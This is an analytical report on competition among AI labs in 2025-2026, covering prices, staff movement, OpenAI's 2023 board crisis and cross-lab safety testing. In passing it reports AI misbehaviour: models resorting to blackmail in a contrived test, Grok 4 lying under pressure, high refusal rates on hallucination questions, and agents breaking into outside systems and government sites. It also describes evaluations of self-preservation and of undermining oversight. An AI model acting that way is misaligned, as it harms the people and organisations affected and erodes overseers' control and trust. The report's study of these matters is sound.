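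The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen much faster than the list price of the best model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper new model, the same score as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than eleven weeks earlier. Meta priced Muse Ember even lower, at $0.10 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

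Buyers who insist on the top model have seen their costs rise instead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the model's cost at $26.54 per task in the index, the highest of the 73 models compared. Fable 5.1 cost $12.99 per task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Anthropic lowered the price per token, but the new model uses so many more tokens that the cost per task doubled.

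Falling prices alone don't prove that rivals forced labs to cut them, because a monopolist's costs would also fall as its engineers learned to run models more efficiently. Competition affects how much of the saving reaches the customer. With three labs within a few points of one another and cheaper models not far behind, a lab that kept the whole saving would risk losing business within weeks. This pressure on prices is probably the clearest constraint that competition has placed on the labs, since no seller wants to charge less, but it gives them no reason to test a model for longer.

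### Models that nobody outside can rank

All these rankings leave out models that labs don't sell. Labs restrict some of these for safety reasons, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Others are still in development. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, expects new releases every two to six weeks and notes that competitors hold back stronger research models.

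A lab that uses its best model to design the next one could build up a lead that customers never see. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

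On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. At the newer rate, an internal model three months ahead of the company's best public one would score about seven points higher. That is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points.

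If every lab held its models back for the same length of time, ranking labs by their public models would still give the right order. Nobody has published figures that would settle whether they do. METR found that adding other labs' models to the trend lowers the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up after trailing in 2025. The other is that earlier models from other labs were more closely tuned to the tests, in which case 1.4 is too low. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

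METR's figures also fit a one-time jump, after which progress would continue at a faster but steady pace. A lead would then stay small enough for rivals to close, as Google did. If each gain instead speeds up the next, a lab a few months ahead could move further ahead while public rankings showed a close race. According to METR, AI could not yet contribute fully autonomously to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic, though researchers there saw signs of it.

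The labs think the advantage matters. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus Anthropic filed in October as a plan built on "closing the loop", his phrase for recursive self-improvement, and a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if that fails. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so one warning doesn't prove much. But Anthropic is telling investors directly that rivals are a reason to hurry the research that might speed up AI the most.

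OpenAI already sells some of this ability. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach "high" for self-improvement in the company's own risk ratings, meaning that it could speed up the development of new AI. Once such a model is public, competitors can learn from it and perhaps use it. A lab keeps its advantage only while it has something better that it has not released.

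### Rivals who own, supply and sell one another

Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after its November listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes, which are loans it can exchange for stock, but an ownership cap that it has chosen to keep prevents this for now. In November 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. It held about 27% after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, though later fundraising will have reduced that stake.

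None of this gives Amazon or Google a formal say in Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), says that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares. Their influence over the company comes from the business it does with them.

Customers who buy Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they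 can see its prices and terms and could favour their own models, and that these ties have already drawn the attention of competition authorities.

Google could therefore hurt Anthropic more than a poor place in any ranking could. But Google would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares, on which each one-dollar fall in Anthropic's share price costs it about $1.8 billion. Google earns money when Claude beats Gemini, and also when Anthropic rents more of its chips.

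Anthropic's other large supplier, SpaceX, has a looser commitment to it. Either side can apparently end the agreement over SpaceX's Colossus data centres with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The rent gives SpaceX a reason to continue, but Anthropic still depends on a competitor that could withdraw. Using several suppliers reduces that risk. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom.

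OpenAI also sells through Amazon, the main backer of its rival Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would be available on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon sells the flagship models of both labs and collects a fee whichever one is ahead.

### Cutting off a customer

Labs have sometimes used their position as suppliers against a competitor. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also ran a rival lab, and OpenAI chose to give up the revenue from Cursor.

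This puts pressure on SpaceX's market position, because one lab is limiting what another can sell. The harm depends on whether programmers can get something as good elsewhere, and they mostly can because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so closely matched. Losing access would have been much more serious if one lab had been far ahead. The close race protects companies that build on these models, as long as they can switch and the remaining labs are willing to sell to them.

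The Cursor case also shows the limits of that protection. A firm that builds its product around one lab's model cannot know who will own it or its competitors a year later. OpenAI also acted against a customer it could do without, while Google and Amazon, which have far more power over Anthropic, have kept supplying it, most likely because they profit from its success.

### Which kinds of power competition has checked

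Competition has kept any lab from gaining a lasting lead in the models that labs sell. First place changes every few months. The company that led in February was well behind by September and briefly first again in October. Buyers can also get the best performance of a few months earlier for a fraction of the cost. This limits what any lab can charge and how badly it can treat customers who are free to leave.

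Frequent changes of lead are good evidence that the labs cannot dominate one another in the market, which somewhat eases Altman and Brockman's worry about concentration of power. But the industry now looks much like the close, visible race that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. A lab that leads by a few points and a few weeks has little time to be careful, and the frequent changes of lead may also be part of why the labs hurry.

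Competition is a much weaker check on the companies that own the data centres. Anthropic can overtake Google on every test and still owe it more than $100 billion for computing power. Competition also does little to constrain what happens inside a lab. Anthropic's customers can leave, but its founders keep control through their special share, and outsiders learn only what it allows METR to publish about its unreleased models.

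The first sign of a lasting lead would be a lab staying in front for much longer than the three months o1 did, or raising prices without losing customers. Anthropic's three-point lead in mid-November is far too small and too recent to count. If Anthropic did pull away, Google and Amazon would be among the companies with the most money to fund a challenger, but they own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

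## Has the movement of staff between labs restrained their managements?

Researchers who dislike how their lab works can threaten to leave for a competitor. Managements have responded by offering staff a great deal of money. There is much less evidence that the threat has made any management more careful, and the largest staff revolt so far helped reinstate a chief executive after the board that was meant to check him had fired him.

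### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Its six directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission, developing AI for the benefit of humanity, ahead of profit, and they could dismiss the chief executive. They were Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

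Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had spent at least a year considering Altman's removal. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Safety was part of the directors' complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. But Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement on safety, as Redmondmag (2023) reported. The two accounts are compatible if the directors' main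 problem was being unable to rely on what Altman told them.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to fire Altman. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and by Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had his lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ people leaving OpenAI. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors discussed a merger that weekend in which the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor, would have taken over OpenAI. He was unhappy about the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, joined a call about the proposal. They were excited by it but raised practical obstacles, and it lapsed almost at once.

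Talks about bringing Altman back broke down on Sunday, and the board appointed Shear. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft, according to CNN (2023).

On Monday the staff published a letter to the board, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted in full. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. They said they might move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless every director resigned and the company reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin counted nearly 500 signatures, and the total later passed 700, out of roughly 770 employees, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his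 part in the firing.

By Tuesday Altman was negotiating the membership of a new board by text message with Microsoft's executives. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and OpenAI announced those three as its new board when he returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director kept from the old board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, according to WRAL TechWire. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

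### Whom Microsoft's offer strengthened

Microsoft's offer strengthened Altman against the board, according to Toner's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage" to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

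Nadella's reasons were competitive. He told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding another company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The staff could therefore probably have found work elsewhere without Microsoft. But Microsoft gave them a way to leave together and work for the same employer and boss. Otherwise, each employee would have had to look for a job alone and guess how many colleagues would also leave.

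The staff also had money at stake. A planned sale of employees' shares had not yet gone through, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. Signing the letter was also the best way to protect a large payment, so the letter is poor evidence of what OpenAI's staff thought about safety.

A more favourable reading is that competition for staff restrained a board that had behaved badly. The directors gave little explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Sutskever himself later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that he told the court he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy the company.

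Even if firing Sam Altman was a mistake, OpenAI's board lost a power that the nonprofit had given it for a reason. Its right to dismiss the chief executive turned out to depend on whether the staff would stay, and any lab's directors now have to consider how many people would follow a popular leader out. Nadella testified that he mostly proposed general business leaders for the new board because he did not think safety was the challenge.

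OpenAI's board also tried to use a rival by seeking a merger with Anthropic, but that needed Anthropic's agreement and probably the cooperation of OpenAI's staff, while Microsoft could make its job offer in a single post. Competition for staff forced a change that OpenAI's directors did not want, and that change left management with less oversight.

### The safety researchers who left in 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He had helped lead its Superalignment Team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, and he told the court that this was the company's most important work for the long term. OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after he left. In his deposition, however, he gave his reason for leaving as a big new vision that seemed better suited to a new company, rather than protest. He founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

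Jan Leike, who led the team with him, did protest, writing on X on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. On 28 May he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also moved to Anthropic in August. But he wrote that he was not leaving OpenAI for lack of support for safety research, and he left Anthropic about six months later. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 paper on cooperation between labs, resigned in October to work outside the industry. OpenAI then dissolved his AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for much more capable AI.

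OpenAI did make one lasting change. On the day Leike announced his move, it set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its members. In September it turned this into a board committee without him and gave it authority to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. He still held the post in May 2026, when Taylor testified that Kolter sat on the nonprofit's board but not the commercial company's.

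It is hard to credit Anthropic with OpenAI's new safety committee. When OpenAI announced the committee, it did not mention the resignations or any competitor, and it presented the committee's task as reviewing safety while the company trained its next model. OpenAI was also under attack that month over exit agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. Leike resigned before he announced a new employer, and he would probably have embarrassed OpenAI just as much if he had gone to a university. The committee also did not address his complaint that his research lacked computing power and attention, since its job was to review releases.

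Amodei argues that companies become more interested in a responsible practice after losing recruits because they hadn't adopted it. When Leike publicly explained why he was leaving OpenAI, the company responded by adding a new layer of oversight, but it also disbanded the team he had led. This only weakly supports Amodei's view.

### Which labs gain and lose staff

The newest measurements come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 and counted research scientists, engineers and similar staff, but not managers, interns or people who deal with customers. Its counts may be too low, because not everyone has a public profile.

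The main measure is the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves. The table also includes an older measure from the venture capital firm SignalFire, whose 2025 figures appear in Fortune (2025). *#2 AI Labs* explains that SignalFire took employees hired at least two years earlier and counted how many were still at the lab at the end of their second year.

| Lab | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
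|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire had already found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

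Zeki's ratio makes growing companies look better than they are at keeping people, because a lab that doubles in size has to hire many more people than it loses. If g is a lab's yearly growth in staff and x the share of its staff who leave in a year, then

hires per leaver = 1 + g / x

Zeki's figures imply that about 7% of staff left Anthropic and 21% left OpenAI, though this is a rough calculation because the growth rates and ratios may cover different periods. SignalFire's two-year figures imply yearly losses of about 11% and 18%, a smaller gap in the same direction. Anthropic does seem to keep its staff better than OpenAI, but by less than the ratios of 22 and 5.7 suggest.

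Neither company's figures record why people moved. Amodei's theory would predict Anthropic's advantage if researchers prefer a more responsible lab, but one would also expect it of a fast-growing private company whose shares might soon be worth much more. Now that Anthropic has listed, later figures might help distinguish between these explanations. Neither dataset separates safety researchers from other staff, so a lab could lose most of the people who worry about safety without a visible change in its ratio.

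### Meta's offers and the replies to them

In the summer of 2025 Meta was behind its competitors, and Zuckerberg tried to catch up by hiring. He created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies with exceptionally large pay packages. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* reports a claim from June 2025 that Meta was losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic despite offers above $2 million a year. The claim came from an X post by one person who had heard of about three such cases that week.

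OpenAI raised its pay. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, it offered more stock than its competitors and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. It also shortened the vesting period for new employees' stock options. Anthropic refused to match individual offers. In a podcast interview that July, Amodei said that doing so would undermine its system of paying people at the same level equally.

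The labs used their missions to persuade people to stay, but did not change those missions in response to Meta. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and argued that OpenAI's stock had more room to rise than Meta's.

OpenAI's pay rises were probably a constraint in the strict sense, since no company wants to pay more for the same people and competition from Meta was an obvious reason to do so. Like the labs' price cuts, the pay rises did not require OpenAI to run any extra tests.

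Pay can also affect whether staff speak up. An employee with a lot of company stock loses money if a public complaint or a delayed release lowers its value. Faster vesting has the opposite effect, because a new employee who objects can leave sooner without giving up shares. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, but the November 2023 letter shows how closely employees' financial interests can match their chief executive's.

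### Google in 2026

Google lost two senior researchers within a day of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him there. Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic* also reports that Arthur Conmy, a Google engineer, said he was going to Anthropic to work on safety. In August Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers.

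Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Competitors paid well, some in shares of companies that had not yet gone public, and morale was poor because Google was behind. Google had also reorganised DeepMind around improving and selling Gemini, which left less room for the open-ended science that had attracted many of its researchers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers and could hold some back for six months, to stop competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think the change made the lab less appealing to people who want to publish, though they infer this mainly from the timing. The case suggests that rivalry can worsen conditions for researchers before giving them somewhere else to go.

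Google seems to have reduced its researchers' freedom further. If departures restrained managements, it should have restored some of that freedom. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese site ifeng, describes a letter that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published around the time of Dean's departure. Pichai wrote that DeepMind would be highly focused on areas that still needed improvement. He had also told investors that releasing models at close to a monthly pace was part of the plan for Gemini 4. 肖 reports that DeepMind asks researchers to spend most of their time on one main project, and argues that Google may gain a steadier schedule by giving up the exploration that once made DeepMind valuable.

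Before he stepped down, Hassabis said that staff moved between all the leading labs and that Google won its fair share. Google also benefited from Dean's departure, since it invested in his company and supplies it with computing power.

### What the law allows

Staff can move easily between American labs partly because most of the labs are in California. State law voids almost any contract that stops a person from working for a competitor, except for people who sell a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states, and workers can sue employers who try to enforce one. A researcher in San Francisco can resign from one lab and start at another within days.

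Employers have more control over departing staff in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, than in California. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Employers can also put a departing employee on "garden leave", a notice period during which the employee is paid but does no work. Outlook Business reports that because of such restrictions Jumper will probably not start at Anthropic until 2027. A year is a long delay in a field where the top model is usually overtaken within weeks. The delay protects Google's secrets, but it also makes managers less worried by a London researcher's threat to leave than by a Californian's.

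Labs in California can still sue over trade secrets. The law protects specific confidential information, such as source code or training data, but not people's general skill. Under federal law a judge cannot block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to hire xAI's staff for their secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI, though she allowed xAI to amend it.

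Such suits may make people more careful about what they take with them, but they have not stopped labs from hiring one another's staff. The labs cannot lawfully agree to stop. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and other technology companies for agreeing not to recruit from each other, and four of them later paid employees $415 million to settle a related lawsuit.

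### What leavers take with them, and whom they leave behind

Staff who move take what they have learned with them, even if they copy no files. Adler had worked on Google's AI coding and Pritzel on training its models, and that experience makes both useful to Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. Holding back a paper for six months does little to keep its findings from a competitor that can hire the people who wrote it.

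Staff who move between labs can spread methods, which makes it easier for a lab that is behind to catch up. This limits the leader's power but can also make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter rivals who know neither their own capability nor each other's face a 50% chance of disaster when µ, the range of capability, is 1. If staff movement spread methods so well that µ fell to 0.5, each team would take only a quarter of full precautions, and the chance of disaster would rise to 75%. The model does not include hiring, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

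Staff movement might also help labs restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if each would soon notice the other speeding up. Recruits could help a lab notice sooner by bringing a general sense of what their old employer is working on, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can say. Nobody has shown that any lab has slowed down because of such information.

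The most consequential group to leave a lab over its direction founded Anthropic. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. According to Sutskever, Altman neither accepted nor rejected these demands. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Their departure created a competitor that now hires many of OpenAI's staff and added another lab to those trying to build the most capable models.

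It also removed people who had been willing to argue with Altman, as did later departures. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in 2023, and Leike and Brundage left in 2024. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. Some of these people may have had more influence outside the company, where they could speak freely, than inside it. But after May 2024, the researchers at OpenAI who shared Leike's worries had to press them without a team of their own or the two leaders best placed to get them computing power.

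## Has criticism, testing or disclosure by one lab changed another's conduct?

In 2025 and 2026 the labs criticised, tested and embarrassed one another several times, but only xAI clearly started doing something its critics had asked for. Researchers risk much less by criticising a rival lab than by criticising their own employer, where they could lose their jobs and shares. They also know which tests a careful developer would have run, and they can try a rival's model as soon as it goes on sale. But outsiders have reason to discount their complaints about a rival's safety, because those complaints also help sell their own lab's products.

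### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, in a livestream that promoted its test scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). It did not publish a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that labs usually issue with a major model. The timing was bad, because an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X the same week.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out Grok 4's missing card on 10 July, before any competitor complained. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". He called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism, and complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether xAI had trained the model for safety. Samuel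 Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", according to Nolan (2025). xAI did not answer Nolan's questions. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Some of its figures are unflattering. On a test that puts models under pressure to contradict their own beliefs, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. With its safeguards removed, it scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology on which human experts score about 22%. xAI said that it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products, and that Grok 4 now refused almost every harmful request in the company's own test set. In a separate test of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, Grok 4 still went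 along with 14% of the harmful ones.

xAI has changed its practice since then. Nolan reported that it had released earlier versions of Grok without published safety tests too. After August 2025 it issued cards for Grok 4.1 that November, for Grok 4.20 the following April, and for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 in the summer of 2026. There may have been a lapse with Grok 4.5. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, says that it launched on 9 July 2026 without a card, though the article appears to be machine-written and is weak evidence. A card did exist by 17 July, so even on Park's account the gap had shrunk from six weeks to about one.

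The change probably took little work. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had already run at least some of the tests and mostly had to write them up. The safeguards may have been a bigger change than the document. xAI credits much of Grok 4's improvement to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and says that these sharply reduced lying. The card doesn't say when xAI wrote those instructions, but if it did so after the complaints, the criticism led to more than a report.

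Nobody at xAI credited the critics, and their posts may not have caused xAI to write the card. But OpenAI and Anthropic, where the critics worked, did shape its contents by publishing their methods. xAI measured flattery with a test designed at Anthropic and persuasion with one designed at OpenAI.

Several things other than criticism from rival labs could have led xAI to publish the card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and its assessments of their risks. Willison warned that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, which is pressure from customers. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, eighteen days before the date on the card. Those rules require developers to document their models, though not to publish a card like this one, and xAI says in the card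 that the evaluated versions are available to customers in the EU.

This is still the nearest thing to a constraint among these episodes. xAI stayed silent for six weeks, which suggests that it did not much want to publish, but it ended up doing what its rivals did. However, European law and the Hitler scandal were also pressing it to publish, and the rivals' criticism may only have made it do so sooner. The standard the critics appealed to was also looser than they implied. Nolan points out that OpenAI and Google had both released models that year before publishing the models' cards.

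xAI has also changed what the cards are for. It opened the Grok 4 card with the risks of malicious use and loss of control. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI, as the lab was by then called, gives the primary purpose as describing what the model can do and where it is most useful. In the one for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI promises that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", which reads like a dig at competitors that switch some requests to a different model. Critics can shame a company into publishing a document, but the company still decides what to put in it.

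xAI adopted another practice without any public shaming. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it trains the model on examples that reason through the company's rules on refusing requests, a method it describes as similar in spirit to one published by Guan and colleagues in 2024. Guan's team worked at OpenAI. The method suits xAI, which wants Grok to refuse clearly illegal requests without refusing merely controversial ones. This is matching without constraint, and it supports Amodei's claim that safety techniques spread when a lab publishes them, though here the technique came from OpenAI.

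### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models while their researchers were criticising xAI. In early summer 2025, each agreed to run its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested the models in simulated situations with some external safeguards switched off, to see how the models themselves behaved. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists what Anthropic looked for: flattery of users, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

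Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, meaning that they behaved as their developers intended at least as often. OpenAI's general-purpose models did worse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with abuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. So was o4-mini, despite its good overall result. No model from either company appeared to be seriously misaligned.

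In OpenAI's (2025) tests for hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but got more wrong. The Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

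The results are more believable than most statements by one lab about another, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with o3 but reported that it did at least as well as Claude. Bias is still possible. Each company chose its own tests, and a model that declines to answer when unsure can look careful to one developer and unhelpful to another. Each company also knew the other would publish on the same day, which may have made them fairer or only more polite.

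There is little evidence that the exercise changed either lab's conduct. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had launched three weeks before the reports came out, was substantially better on flattery and hallucination. But OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April, before the exercise began, so it already had reason to work on flattery. The tests of Claude suggested that it should answer more questions and resist jailbreaks better, which Anthropic would have wanted anyway. The exercise covered only models already on sale, so it could not have delayed a release.

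The two companies spent some staff time and suffered a little embarrassment. Unlike xAI, each named the other openly, but they were describing cooperation that both had chosen, which is not a constraint.

Both companies described the exercise as a pilot. It probably did not become a regular check on the most advanced models, since OpenAI was still complaining fifteen months later that it could not tell how other labs' safety standards compared with its own. Even repeating the 2025 tests every year would not have let OpenAI make that comparison, because the tests measured how released models behave and not how long a lab tests a model before letting its own staff use it.

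Another weakness is that a lab that agrees to a rival's tests can later withdraw the access they require. About four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but it promised to keep access open for safety tests and performance comparisons.

Labs mostly test one another without asking. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that gave models few options and strong reasons to misbehave, and top systems from OpenAI, Google and others often resorted to blackmail. Later, participants in a research programme at Anthropic worked with Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, to write more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of these scenarios, even when they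 came from the same company.

Such results are useful to researchers but rarely give one lab an advantage over another, because Anthropic's models have usually shown some of the same faults. This is the case Hirschman described, in which every seller's product has the same fault. A buyer who reads that most leading models will resort to blackmail in a contrived test learns little about which one to buy.

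### Disclosing accidents in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all made disclosures within about ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An attack on its own systems |
| July, after the 20th | OpenAI | Its agents had probably carried out that attack |
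| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April |
| 5 August | Meta | An incident of its own |
| September | Anthropic | A fourth incident |
| September | Google | An incident of its own |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had probed US government websites |

In OpenAI's case, the victim disclosed the attack first. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. No other lab had any part in this. A company gains little by keeping quiet once a victim has announced a break-in and investigators may find the culprit anyway.

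Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is the best candidate for a case in which one lab influenced another. Anadolu Agency reported that the break-ins had happened during evaluations going back to April, so Anthropic disclosed events up to three months old within ten days of OpenAI's discovery. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's trouble led Anthropic to check its own records, or made it easier to publish something it already knew. But three organisations had been broken into, and any of them might have noticed the intrusion or told a reporter. Knowing when Anthropic began its review would do much to settle the question.

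The order of events is weaker evidence of influence for Meta and Google. Meta's disclosure came six days after Anthropic's, which is close enough to suggest that one prompted the other, but both companies could also have been carrying out reviews that they started in July. Google's came a month or more later, when victims, reporters and government officials were all asking whether other labs had had similar accidents. The dates would look the same whether a company disclosed because a competitor had just done so or because it expected someone else to reveal the incident first.

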